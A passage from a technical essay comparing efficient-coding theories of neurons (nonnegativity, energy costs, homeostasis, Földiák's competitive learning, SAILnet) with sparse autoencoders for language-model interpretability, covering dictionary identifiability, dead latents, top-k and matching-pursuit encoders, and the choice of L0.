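The other new assumption is that each neuron's rate is a linear function of the variables plus a baseline. Whittington and colleagues show why it matters with a counterexample that uses four neurons and the same two variables. One neuron fires in proportion to $(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt2$ when that quantity is positive, and a partner fires when it is negative. A second pair does the same for $(s_1-s_2)/\sqrt2$. None of the four needs a baseline. Every neuron mixes both variables, yet the code costs only 2/3, while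 the best linear code with output weights of the same total size costs 4/3. (The linear cost is lower than 2.67 because the counterexample allows larger output weights.)

Two pairs of neurons aligned to $s_1$ and $s_2$ would also have an energy of exactly 2/3. Once neurons can split a variable between them, as ON and OFF cells in the retina do, the meaningful code no longer uses less energy than the mixed one by this measure.

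Real neurons are not linear, so the case that each would encode one variable depends on simulations. Whittington and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of six independent variables. Units in a shallow network became selective for single variables only when the network had nonnegative activity and penalties on both activity and weights. In a deep network whose inputs were distorted mixtures of the variables, the early layers stayed mixed and the later ones became modular. These results are encouraging evidence about trained networks, but they don't prove that nonlinear neurons must behave this way.

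### A sparsity penalty works only for sparse variables

Whittington and colleagues also tried sparsity penalties of different strengths on the same six-variable task, but none made the units modular.

In the two-variable example, if activity can be negative, an L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the units' activity. These average 0.5 each for aligned units, a total of 1. The total is only 0.94 for units rotated by 45 degrees, so the penalty slightly favours mixing the two variables.

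The preference reverses when the variables are rarely present. If each variable is zero 90% of the time and otherwise equally likely to be 1 or −1, the aligned units have a total penalty of 0.2, against 0.27 for the rotated ones, because a single nonzero variable turns on both rotated units. Whittington and colleagues saw the same reversal with data from six categories, only one of which was present at a time. With that data, a sparsity penalty gave each unit one category.

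A sparsity penalty can therefore push units to represent real variables, but only if the variables are sparse themselves. The presence of Arabic text is sparse because most text contains none, but position and brightness are not, since an object always has some value of each.

### Which combinations occur

Independence is a stronger condition than a modular code needs, but a lack of correlation is not enough. For example, suppose $s_1$ and $s_2$ still run from −1 to 1 but never reach their extremes together, so that the pairs of values fill only the diamond where $|s_1|+|s_2|\le1$. The variables are still uncorrelated. Aligned neurons need a baseline of 1, as before, but neurons rotated by 45 degrees now need only 0.71.

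| Values that occur | Code | Total variance | Squared baselines | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | Aligned | 0.67 | 2 | 2.67 |
| Whole square | Mixed, weights 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.67 | 3.92 | 4.59 |
| Diamond only | Aligned | 0.33 | 2 | 2.33 |
| Diamond only | Mixed, rotated 45 degrees | 0.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, worked out exactly when mixing wins in a linear network that rebuilds its variables perfectly. For two variables with a mean of zero, each reaching at least as far above zero as below it, the cheapest code is modular if every pair of nonzero weights satisfies

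$$\big(\min[w_1s_1+w_2s_2]\big)^2+2w_1w_2\langle s_1s_2\rangle \;>\; (w_1\min s_1)^2+(w_2\min s_2)^2$$

The minimum on the left is over the combinations that actually occur, and the angle brackets mean an average. The first term is the squared baseline of a mixed neuron, and the second adjusts for correlation. The right-hand side is the total for two separate neurons. With both weights equal to 1, the left side is 4 for the square and the right side is 2, so separate neurons use less energy. For the diamond, the left side is 1 and the right side is still 2, so a mixed neuron uses less.

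For uncorrelated variables that run from −1 to 1, we can picture the condition by plotting the observed pairs as points and stretching a rubber band around them. The lowest-energy code is modular if the band encloses a circle of radius 1. The square encloses this circle, but the diamond doesn't. If we trim all four corners of the square equally, the code stays modular until we have removed about 17% of the area. When the variables are correlated, an ellipse replaces the circle.

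Only the outermost points affect the rubber band, so a single data point can change which code uses the least energy. If we add one point at each corner of the square to a large dataset that fills the diamond, the lowest-energy code becomes modular. Removing any one of those four points makes it mixed again. Dorrell and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a dataset that contained one critical point, and deleting that point changed the optimal network from a modular code to a mixed one.

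A brain is unlikely to reorganise its neurons because of one missing observation. The extreme sensitivity comes from requiring perfect reconstruction, which forces each neuron's baseline to allow for the worst case. When Dorrell and colleagues let the network reconstruct less accurately to save energy, it ignored very improbable points.

The broader pattern also appeared in nonlinear networks. In one experiment, a network received an image with a single lit pixel and had to output which region the pixel was in and its position within that region. When the images covered every combination of region and position, separate units encoded the two. Removing extreme combinations made individual units encode a mix of both. Removing combinations along the diagonal, or correlating region and position while keeping every combination possible, had much less effect.

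Whether a unit is modular therefore depends partly on the inputs the network has received. If two properties never take their extreme values together, an efficient network may encode them in the same units, even though a person would call them separate concepts.

### Why grid cells sometimes respond to rewards

Grid cells, in the brain's entorhinal cortex, fire when an animal is at any point on a hexagonal lattice of locations. They usually seem to signal position alone. In 2019, however, Charlotte Boccara and colleagues found that putting rewards in an arena shifted the firing locations towards the rewards, so that the cells signalled a mixture of position and reward. The same year, William Butler and colleagues found that rewards rotated the lattice but that the cells still signalled position alone.

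Whittington and colleagues first attributed this to whether reward and position were independent. But the two were dependent in both experiments, because Butler's animals were also much more likely to find rewards in some places than in others.

Dorrell and colleagues attribute the difference to which combinations of position and reward could occur. Boccara's group kept the possible reward locations fixed for the whole day, so many combinations never occurred. Butler's group alternated periods of fixed reward locations with periods of random ones, so every combination was possible, though some were rare.

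To test this, Dorrell and colleagues trained linear networks to track their own position and their displacement from a reward. In some simulated rooms the reward was at one of two fixed locations, and in others it could be anywhere. The networks kept separate units for position and reward as the share of rooms with fixed reward locations increased, and mixed the two variables in the same units only when every room was of that kind.

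The theory fits both experiments, but the researchers developed it after the results were known, and the two studies also differed in other ways. A stronger test would vary the share of random rewards within one laboratory and look for the point where grid cells begin to shift. The theory also explains only one source of mixed selectivity, in which single neurons respond to combinations of variables.

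### When the tuning of single neurons is unique

Even if a population's code is optimal, what each neuron responds to could be arbitrary. Rotating the population's activity, as in the 45-degree example, changes what each neuron responds to but preserves the similarities between the population's responses. If every rotation were equally good, recording one neuron at a time would reveal little.

*Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) shows that nonnegative firing often rules out such rotations. Suppose that each of two neurons sometimes fires while the other is silent, so that the responses include (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating the axes by 30 degrees would turn the second response into (−0.5, 0.87), which requires a negative firing rate. The only change that keeps every rate nonnegative is swapping the two neurons. If neither neuron ever fires alone, the axes can rotate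 somewhat without making any rate negative, and a different pair of tuning curves (each neuron's responses across all inputs) would do equally well.

Their theorem gives a more general condition of the same type. If the observed responses spread out far enough to surround a suitable ellipse, every optimal network contains the same set of neurons, apart from their order. The theorem helps explain why grid cells come in separate groups with different lattice spacings. The tuning of cells from two groups is unique unless the spatial frequency of one lattice is close to a whole-number multiple of the other's.

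The theorem is a good reason to take the tuning of single neurons seriously, but it has limits. It assumes that the population is already optimal, and the underlying argument that only one pattern of similarities is optimal generally requires more neurons than inputs. A neuron's tuning could also be unique and still combine several variables.

*Convex Efficient Coding* also removes the requirement that the variables affect the data at right angles. When two variables push the data in similar directions, a code needs smaller weights if the same neurons carry both. This changes the shape of the ellipse and can make an otherwise modular code mixed, or the reverse. The resulting condition is necessary and sufficient for recovering the variables, and Dorrell and colleagues believe it is the first such condition for this type of problem. But the data must have more dimensions than there are variables.

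### Concept-specific units without a sparsity penalty

The variables in these proofs are simple quantities such as position. In *A unified neural representation model for spatial and conceptual computations*, Haga, Oseki and Fukai (2025) applied similar constraints to words. For their model of the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex, they took 9,376 words from English Wikipedia and measured how strongly each word predicted that another would soon follow, compared with chance. They then compressed the resulting table so that each word became a pattern of activity across 300 nonnegative units.

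Many units responded most strongly to words with a common theme, such as games or presidents. Removing the nonnegativity constraint made the units significantly less specific. Concept-specific units also emerged without a sparsity penalty, in a version that only discouraged correlations between units. Activity in that version was not sparse, and a word's most active unit accounted for only about 5% of the word's total activity on average.

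Haga and colleagues then tested whether the units were useful for analogies. Subtracting the pattern for Germany from the pattern for Berlin and adding the result to the pattern for France should give approximately the pattern for Paris. In their model, changing only 2 of the 300 units worked nearly as well as changing them all, apparently because one unit stood for countries and another for capitals. Continuous bag-of-words, an older method of representing words, had units that looked about as specific but failed this test. So even if a unit's strongest words all fit one label, changing that unit may not switch the concept on or off separately.

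The model also included pressure to decorrelate these units, so nonnegativity did not produce them by itself. The results come from a simulation, so they show how concept-specific neurons could arise but don't establish that they arise this way in people.

### More features than dimensions

The modularity theorems do not apply to SAEs, even though SAEs also combine nonnegative units with an activity penalty and a limit on the size of the output weights.

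One obstacle to applying the theorem to a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is that ReLU makes the encoder nonlinear. A latent can be zero for most inputs, so it needs no baseline, and the argument that mixing raises the baseline no longer applies. This makes an SAE closer to the four-neuron counterexample than to the theorem. If anything in SAE training favours real features, it is more likely to be the L1 penalty acting on features that are rare. That is reasonable to hope for with topics and languages, but less so with properties that every text has to some degree, such as formality.

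Superposition is the other obstacle, because it gives a model more features than dimensions, while the theorems for mixed data require at least as many input dimensions as variables. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes the same gap in a related theorem about recovering features, which assumes equal numbers of features and dimensions. It adds that an SAE can still return a reconstruction when the features violate its assumptions.

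The earlier toy model stored directions for French, cooking and law in two neurons. French at strength 1.2 together with cooking and law, each at strength 1, adds up to (0, 0), the same activation as a text with none of the three, so no method could tell these cases apart from the activation alone. To recover more features than dimensions, we have to assume that few of them are present at once.

### When a sparse dictionary is unique

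With that assumption, there are conditions under which the true dictionary is the only solution. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, considered data made by adding up at most $k$ directions from a dictionary of $m$. Their theorems guarantee that any other dictionary of the same size that fits the data is the true one, apart from the order and scale of its directions, if the following conditions hold:

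- **Distinct codes give distinct data.** No two different combinations of up to $k$ directions add up to the same vector. This is the spark condition, and it requires every set of $2k$ directions to be linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.
- **The fit is exact.** The learned dictionary also uses at most $k$ directions for each sample, and it rebuilds every sample without error.
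- **The samples cover every combination.** One version of the theorem needs $k+1$ randomly drawn samples for each possible set of $k$ directions, which makes $(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$ samples in total.

The proof is geometric. All samples built from the same $k$ directions lie in a flat, $k$-dimensional slice of the space. If $k+1$ random samples fit into one such slice, they almost certainly came from the same set of directions, so we can identify the slices from the samples. Any other dictionary that fits the data must produce the same slices. The overlap between slices is built from the directions they share, and comparing enough overlaps isolates each direction.

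In the toy model with one feature at a time, $m=3$ and $k=1$, so six samples are enough. With two features at a time, the spark condition fails because different combinations can give the same result. French and cooking, both at strength 1, give (0.4, 0.8), but so do French at −0.2 and law at −1. Requiring nonnegative strengths would rule out the second combination. Hillar and Sommer's theorems do not use that restriction, so an SAE with nonnegative latents could in principle recover features in some cases the theorems don't cover.

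Klindt and colleagues base an optimistic argument on results like these. Theory suggests that networks trained to classify represent the underlying variables linearly. If those variables are sparse enough, sparse coding should recover them from superposition. The argument is sound given its assumptions, but whether it applies to a particular language model depends on the model's activity.

### Does language-model activity meet the conditions?

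The spark condition is probably the smallest difficulty. For an SAE with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active at a time, trained on 768-dimensional activation vectors, the condition requires every set of 80 directions to be linearly independent. Almost any randomly chosen dictionary of this size would satisfy it, since up to 768 random directions are almost always independent. Checking a particular learned dictionary is harder. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) points out that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method can solve large cases efficiently.

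The other two conditions are much harder to meet. There are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 latents out of 4,096, so the guarantee would require about 10⁹⁸ samples. But Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs of this size on 512 million tokens (words or word fragments). Hillar and Sommer's sample count guarantees success but may be far higher than necessary, and they cite computer experiments that succeeded with less data.

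More data would not fix the problem if some combinations of features never occur. Nelson and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee that doesn't require every combination, but each feature must still appear with a sufficiently varied set of other features. In particular, a feature must not always appear with the same other feature. Many pairs in language break this rule. For instance, every passage about dachshunds is also about dogs, so a method could learn "dachshund" as its own direction or as "dachshund plus dog" and rebuild the data equally well.

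Real SAEs also don't fit their data exactly. Song and colleagues (2025) show in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that a top-k SAE with exactly $k$ active latents and no reconstruction error would satisfy the spark condition. The standard top-k SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model, had a squared error of about 0.17 on activation vectors scaled to length 1. We also have no reason to expect every token to involve the same number of features.

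When reconstruction is imperfect, the dictionary alone may not determine which latents are active. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents for the same input. Even a small error can allow this ambiguity, because some combinations of directions may be almost interchangeable. Their weaker guarantee therefore requires both a low reconstruction error and that directions that occur together be nearly perpendicular.

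To see how much this matters in practice, Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of SAEs from different random starts. They measured how closely the matched dictionary directions agreed, and what share of the latents active in either SAE were active in both. They did this for the standard top-k SAE and for modified versions. One let latents take negative values, another also penalised overlap between directions likely to occur together, and a third added an encoder that refines its output over five steps.

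| Data | SAE version | Agreement of directions | Shared active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 4,096 known features | Standard top-k | 0.61 | 11% |
| Artificial, 4,096 known features | All three modifications | 0.999 | 99.7% |
| Pythia-160M | Standard top-k | 0.81 | 40% |
| Pythia-160M | Negative values allowed | 0.87 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | All three modifications | 0.80 | 38% |

On artificial data made of truly sparse sums of independent random directions, the fully modified SAE learned almost the same features in every training run. On the language model, it had the lowest reconstruction error of any version, but its features were slightly less consistent across runs than the standard SAE's.

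Allowing negative values helped on the language model, even though nonnegativity is so useful in the theories of the brain. In the linear brain models, nonnegativity fixes the axes by making each neuron spend energy on a baseline level of activity. But a nonnegative SAE latent can signal only one side of a direction, so SAEs often learn pairs of latents that point in nearly opposite directions, which can split one direction in two.

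Nelson and colleagues attribute the poor agreement of the fully modified SAE to the difficulty of training it rather than a limit on what its encoder can compute. Another possibility is that the activity of Pythia-160M is not a sparse sum of 4,096 fixed directions, in which case there would be no true dictionary of that kind. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Either way, SAEs trained on this model do not yet recover a unique set of features, and the theorems give no reason to treat one trained SAE's features as the true ones.

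## Competition and homeostasis between units

The proofs about low-energy codes describe the best code for a whole population but don't explain how the population could find it when each neuron has access only to the signals at its own synapses. In 1990 Peter Földiák proposed a network that learns a sparse code from local information alone. Its units strengthen their connections to inputs that make them fire and inhibit other units that often fire at the same time. They also slowly adjust their thresholds to keep their average firing rate near a target, a form of regulation called homeostasis.

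### Földiák's three rules

Every unit receives the same inputs $x_j$, each of which is 0 or 1. Unit $i$ becomes active when its total drive is positive:

$$u_i=\sum_j q_{ij}x_j-\sum_k w_{ik}y_k-t_i$$

Here $q_{ij}$ is the weight on input $j$, $w_{ik}$ is how strongly unit $k$ inhibits unit $i$, and $t_i$ is the threshold. The output $y_k$ is 1 if unit $k$ is active and 0 if not. Each unit's activity changes the inhibition of the others, so the network takes some time to settle. It then updates its connections and thresholds. Lecture notes from the University of Miyazaki, *自己組織化神経回路モデル (3)* (2009), give the three rules:

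$$\Delta q_{ij}=\beta\,y_i(x_j-q_{ij})\qquad \Delta w_{ik}=\alpha(y_iy_k-p^2)\qquad \Delta t_i=\gamma(y_i-p)$$

The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the speed of learning, and $p$ is the target rate.

The rule for $q$ is Hebbian, meaning that it strengthens connections between an input and a unit that are active together. A unit's weights change only when it fires. They then move slightly towards the current input, so they end up close to the average of the inputs that make the unit fire.

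The rule for $w$ increases the inhibition between two units whenever both fire and reduces it slightly otherwise. The two changes balance when the units fire together on a fraction $p^2$ of inputs, as two independent units with rate $p$ would. Without this inhibition, many units could learn the same pattern.

With $p=1/8$ and $\gamma=0.02$ in the threshold rule, a unit's threshold rises by 0.0175 each time it fires and falls by 0.0025 each time it stays silent. The threshold stops drifting when the unit fires for one input in eight.

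Földiák tested the network on an 8-by-8 pixel grid in which each of the 16 rows and columns lit up with probability 1/8, independently of the others. Inputs contained two lines on average. The network had 16 units and no labels, yet after 1,200 inputs each unit had learned to respond to one line. A unit for the third row would have weights near 1 for that row's pixels and about 0.23 for the others, which is how often other lines cover those pixels.

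The task suited the rules unusually well. There was one unit for each line, and the target rate in a reimplementation on notebook.community equals the frequency of each line, 1/8. Földiák's other experiment suited them less well. It presented 82 printed characters to 16 units, with each character appearing as often as in a sample of English text. The units produced only 48 distinct patterns, with between zero and four units active, and the characters k, B, R and F all shared one pattern. The code still kept 4.22 of the original 4.34 bits of information, so most of the characters that shared a pattern must have been rare.

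### SAILnet and natural images

Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011), in *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, applied similar rules to photographs. In their network, SAILnet, incoming signals charge up each model neuron until it reaches its threshold, fires a spike and resets. The rules for inhibition and thresholds are Földiák's, with $y_i$ replaced by $n_i$, the number of spikes that the neuron fires in response to an image. The rule for input weights differs slightly:

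$$\Delta q_{ij}=\beta\,n_i(x_j-n_iq_{ij})$$

The network had 1,536 neurons and represented each 256-pixel patch with about 75 spikes, or 0.05 per neuron. After training, its neurons had the same variety of receptive fields as simple cells in the macaque's V1, including small round spots that Olshausen and Field's original program had not reproduced.

None of SAILnet's rules measures how well the network rebuilds the image. In Olshausen and Field's program, each pattern changes according to the error left by the whole population, which we can write in the same notation as

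$$\Delta q_{ij}=\beta\,n_i\Big(x_j-\sum_m n_mq_{mj}\Big)$$

A synapse can't follow this rule, because the sum includes the activity and weights of every other neuron. But Zylberberg and colleagues prove that SAILnet's local rule approximates it when few neurons are active and their activity is uncorrelated. The thresholds keep activity low, and the inhibition keeps it uncorrelated. Reconstruction stops a sparse code from assigning its patterns arbitrarily, and competition allows local learning to achieve reconstruction, so competition affects what the patterns mean as well as how much energy the neurons use.

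SAILnet is not fully local. As *Representation Learning using Event-based STDP* (2017) points out, its rules use the number of spikes over a whole image presentation, so each synapse would have to keep a count for as long as the image is shown.

### How real neurons regulate their firing

Real neurons have at least two mechanisms that resemble the moving threshold. In synaptic scaling, a neuron strengthens or weakens its excitatory synapses together. In intrinsic plasticity, it changes its ion channels so that the same input current produces more or fewer spikes.

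In the key 1998 experiment on synaptic scaling, Gina Turrigiano and colleagues studied neurons from rat cortex grown in a dish. Blocking the neurons' spikes for two days strengthened their excitatory synapses. When the researchers blocked inhibition instead, the neurons at first fired much more, but over 48 hours their excitatory synapses weakened and their firing rates returned almost to normal. Each synapse appeared to change in proportion to its original strength, so an input three times as strong as another would still be three times as strong after scaling.

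Földiák's rule is closer to intrinsic plasticity, because changing the threshold doesn't change the input weights. In 1999, Niraj Desai and colleagues found that cultured cortical neurons also became easier to excite after two days without spikes. These experiments show that neurons regulate their activity, but not how this regulation affects what neurons represent, because the cultured cells received no images.

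### Learning with and without homeostasis

In *Role of homeostasis in learning sparse representations*, Perrinet (2010) tested this in a computer model by training two dictionaries of 324 patterns each on the same photographs, one with homeostasis and one without. For every image patch, the program picked the pattern that matched best, subtracted its contribution and repeated this on what remained. It then adjusted the chosen patterns to reduce the leftover error.

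Without homeostasis, a pattern that happens to resemble a sharp edge early on matches many patches, so the program picks it often. It then learns faster than the rest, which makes the program pick it even more. Perrinet's version of homeostasis compares each pattern's score on a patch with that pattern's own earlier scores. Suppose a well-trained edge scores 3, which is ordinary for it, while a blurry pattern scores 1.8, higher than it scored on 95% of earlier patches. The program picks the blurry pattern, which then has a chance to improve.

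With homeostasis, the dictionary consisted of edge-like patterns similar to the receptive fields of simple cells. Without it, some patterns were spread out or looked like fine texture. The dictionary learned without homeostasis was slightly worse at rebuilding images from a given number of active patterns, and much worse when a decoder received only the order in which the program had picked the patterns, a rough stand-in for the timing of spikes. Olshausen and Field's program, which has a cruder form of homeostasis that adjusts the size of each pattern, gave results between these two.

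The textured patterns were less efficient, which suggests that learning got stuck, rather than that homeostasis suppressed real features of photographs. But even with homeostasis, efficiency did not determine what each unit should represent. In very long training runs, individual edges slowly changed orientation while the dictionary's overall efficiency stayed the same.

### Dead latents and top-k selection

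An SAE can also develop dead latents, which ReLU sets to zero for every input. No gradient reaches a dead latent's weights, so it can stay inactive for the rest of training.

One remedy is to replace dead latents with new random directions. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, did this every 15,000 training steps for an SAE with 16,896 latents on the small language model GPT-2, but 11% of the latents were still dead at the end. Another is to add an auxiliary term to the training loss. In a common version, this term trains dead latents to predict the part of the activation that the live ones did not reconstruct, which gives the dead latents a gradient again.

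Both remedies resemble homeostasis, but they only keep latents from falling permanently silent. They set no target for how often a live latent should be active. This difference affects what latents can represent.

*k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) proposed top-k selection as a fast form of sparse coding. Under this rule, units compete to be among the k most active instead of inhibiting each other in pairs. In SAILnet, neurons with overlapping receptive fields inhibit each other most strongly. The top-k rule ignores overlap, so two latents with nearly the same direction can both stay active.

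Two popular variants let the number of active latents vary between inputs. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch of inputs. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. This is the closest SAE counterpart to Földiák's moving threshold, but training adjusts it to lower the overall loss, not to reach a target activation rate for each latent.

### What a one-pass encoder misses

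In SAILnet, units inhibit one another repeatedly over 50 time steps before the network settles on a response. A standard SAE has no such process. Its output can fall short of the best sparse code for the same activation, and the size of this shortfall is called the amortisation gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) traces the gap to the restricted form of the encoder.

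O'Neill and colleagues prove that a one-pass encoder must have such a gap when a model stores more features than it has dimensions and at least two of those features can be present at once. We can follow the argument in the earlier toy model, which stores French, cooking and law in two neurons.

When French is present alone at strength 1, the French latent should be 1 and the others zero, so before ReLU the others can have any value of zero or less. The same holds for cooking alone. Before ReLU, the encoder only multiplies and adds, so its values for a text with both features are the sums of those for each feature alone. In the toy model, the French latent gets 1 from French and −0.6 from cooking, which is why the SAE's values for the two features together came out far too low.

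When cooking was the only active feature, ReLU turned the −0.6 into zero, but it can't remove the −0.6 from a positive sum. The French latent is correct only if cooking contributes exactly zero to it, and the same must hold for every pair of features. The encoder would then need three independent outputs, but two neurons can't provide them. In general, $N$ features require a table of values with rank $N$, but the activation's $M$ dimensions limit the rank to $M$.

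The theorem requires the encoder to recover every possible sparse combination exactly. O'Neill and colleagues point out that it is compatible with earlier proofs that simple encoders can succeed with high probability on typical data. But the gap does appear in practice. On artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions and three features active at a time, a full search recovered the features' strengths over 10% better than an SAE.

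Results on GPT-2 were more mixed. O'Neill and colleagues compared a standard SAE with two other encoders: one with an extra hidden layer, and a locally competitive algorithm, in which units inhibit one another over 100 steps. They scored a latent by having one copy of GPT-4o write an explanation from the examples that activated it most strongly, and another copy use that explanation to predict whether new examples would activate it.

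| Encoder | Reconstruction error | Average active latents | Dead latents | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 0.061 | 36 | 11% | About 0.6 |
| Extra hidden layer | 0.055 | 31 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Repeated competition | 0.070 | 19 | None | About 0.6 |

The competitive method used about half as many latents as the standard SAE and left none dead, but its latents were no easier to explain. O'Neill and colleagues had not tuned it for a problem of this size, so it might do better with tuning. Still, the most interpretable latents came from an encoder without competition.

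### Choosing latents one at a time

Matching pursuit, which Perrinet used for images, is a simpler way to add competition to an SAE. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) describes the resulting SAE as a top-k SAE that selects its latents one at a time instead of all at once.

Suppose the directions for "dog" and "wolf" have an overlap of 0.8, while "French" is perpendicular to both. A French text about a dog contains "dog" at strength 1 and "French" at strength 0.3. An encoder whose rows equal these directions gives "dog" 1, "wolf" 0.8 and "French" 0.3. The top-k rule with $k=2$ keeps "dog" and "wolf". Matching pursuit also picks "dog" first, but then subtracts its contribution from the input. This reduces the score for "wolf" to zero, so it picks "French" next.

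In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) tested the matching pursuit SAE on images of handwritten digits. With 10 active latents per image, it reconstructed the images better than four standard types of SAE, and it kept improving as the dictionary grew while the others levelled off. It first selected latents that looked like whole digits and then added pen strokes. Its dictionary contained more overlapping directions than the other dictionaries, but the latents it chose for any one image overlapped less.

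Matching pursuit can still pick the wrong feature. Suppose a "poodle" direction has an overlap of 0.6 with both "dog" and "French". If a French text is about a dog that isn't a poodle, and "dog" and "French" both have strength 1, "poodle" gets a value of 1.2. Matching pursuit therefore picks "poodle" first and has no step for removing it.

### What a shared target does to meaning

A target rate limits which concepts a unit can represent, depending on how common they are. Suppose every unit must be active for exactly 2% of inputs, and a concept is present in 10% of them. One unit can't respond to every instance, so the concept needs five units, each covering a fifth of the instances.

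Inhibition reduces the overlap between the units' responses. If each of the five units responded to a random fifth of the instances, any two would be active together on 0.4% of inputs. Földiák's rule allows only 0.04%, so the units would learn to respond to different instances. For French text, one might respond to recipes and another to legal documents. These could be real concepts, but no single unit would represent French as a whole.

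Rare concepts have the opposite problem. A unit that responded only to a concept present in 0.4% of inputs would fire too rarely, so its threshold would fall until other things activated it as well. To reach the 2% target, the unit would have to respond to five such concepts, even if they had nothing in common.

This calculation is idealised, and its result need not hold for real codes. It assumes that the five rare concepts never occur together and that units are either on or off. SAILnet's target is an average number of spikes, so a neuron could meet it while representing only one rare concept, by firing five spikes each time that concept occurs. Zylberberg and colleagues also found that average rates in the trained network varied widely instead of all matching the target, because each update pushes a threshold a little too far up or down.

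Standard SAEs avoid the problem by having no target rate. In Costa and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, top-k and JumpReLU SAEs used some latents very often and others rarely. The plain ReLU and matching pursuit versions used their latents about equally often, although no rule required it. These results may not carry over to language, where common and rare concepts differ much more in frequency. In O'Neill and colleagues' SAE for GPT-2, the average latent was active on about 0.2% of tokens. If every latent had to match that average, a property found in one token in ten would need about 47 latents to cover it.

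### Too few or too many active latents

Most SAEs limit the average number of latents active per input (L0). For every feature to have its own latent, L0 should equal the average number of features present per input. Researchers have usually treated L0 as a free choice between sparsity and accuracy. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that the wrong L0 changes what the latents represent.

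Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial activations from five perpendicular features, with two present on average, and made one feature more likely to occur with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started another SAE from the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each took on part of the feature that tended to occur with them.

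For example, suppose "dog" is always present at strength 1, and "leash" is present half the time, also at strength 1 and in a perpendicular direction. If only one latent can be active, a latent aligned exactly with "dog" leaves an average squared error of 0.5. Tilting it 32 degrees towards "leash" cuts the error to 0.19, so the SAE reconstructs its input better with a latent that represents "dog" less accurately.

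When two features rarely occur together, the latent for one mixes in a negative amount of the other. For example, a latent for French poetry might include a negative amount of the Harry Potter feature.

A larger test used 50 features, with 11 present on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while an SAE with the true features had an error of 4.88, so anyone choosing between them by reconstruction error would reject the correct one. When L0 was too low, every latent mixed features. At an L0 of 18, some latents did too, but many remained correct. The SAE learned the right features when L0 started too high and was lowered to 11 during training, but not when L0 started too low and was raised.

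With L0 set to 11, the SAE recovered all 50 features, even though the most common was present in 34.5% of inputs and the rarest in 5%. Dividing the same total activity equally would have given each latent a target of being active on 22% of inputs. The latent for the most common feature would then have missed over a third of its instances, and the latent for the rarest would have been active mostly on inputs without that feature. The experiment didn't test an equal target, but it shows that a limit on total activity can work well when features differ in frequency.

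Nobody knows the right L0 for a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated it by measuring how much the dictionary's directions overlap, since mixing makes latents more alike. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for two small models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 of about 200 also did best on a benchmark of over 100 tasks that involve predicting known properties from a few latents. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so their latents may well be mixtures.

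A single L0 may not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750, some of the Gemma SAE's latents seemed to become purer while others became more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this L0 was too low for some latents and too high for others. JumpReLU SAEs, which can adjust each latent's threshold, did better than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0.

These findings also weaken the argument from energy. If a brain area has too little energy to activate one neuron for each feature in a scene, the same argument would favour neurons that mix features that tend to occur together. Sparser activity could therefore make neurons less meaningful, though this is an extrapolation from linear models.

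### Keeping units usable without dictating their content

One could reply that homeostasis regulates how often a unit fires, while the input weights determine what it fires for. Synaptic scaling fits this account because it preserves the relative strengths of a neuron's inputs. Perrinet's results fit it too. Homeostasis helped every pattern to learn, but by the end of training all the patterns needed the same adjustment, so Perrinet could ignore homeostasis when coding new images.

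The reply is convincing for edges because an edge at one position is about as common as the same edge a few pixels away, so using units equally does little harm. People, topics and languages vary far more in frequency. Regulation can also change what a neuron responds to while keeping its firing rate steady. In underfed mice, for example, V1 neurons kept their usual firing rates but became less selective.

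Whether all neurons have the same target firing rate affects which concepts each can represent alone. In 2016 Keith Hengen and colleagues followed individual V1 neurons in freely moving rats for days after closing one eye. Each neuron's firing rate changed and then returned to its own earlier level, not to a level common to all the neurons. A single neuron could therefore represent a common concept if its target was high, or a rare one if its target was low. This would work best if the target adapted to what the neuron had learned to represent. A target set before learning would still limit which concepts the neuron could represent alone.

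## Dictionary size and feature splitting

A network with many units can use several for one common concept and still have some left for rare concepts. Visual cortex seems to have plenty of units. A monkey's V1 contains on the order of ten million neurons, while each eye sends the brain only about a million fibres. In 1997 Olshausen and Field proposed that V1 uses an overcomplete code, but the dictionaries they had trained were only about twice as large as the input.

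### New kinds of pattern in larger image dictionaries

Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland (2009) trained much larger dictionaries in *Learning real and complex overcomplete representations from the statistics of natural images*. Their image patches had 256 pixels, but filtering the images beforehand left only about 100 independent dimensions. They started with a dictionary of 100 patterns, then trained dictionaries 2.5, 5 and 10 times as large as the input. At each of these larger sizes, they tried sparsity levels of 10%, 5% and 1% of the patterns active.

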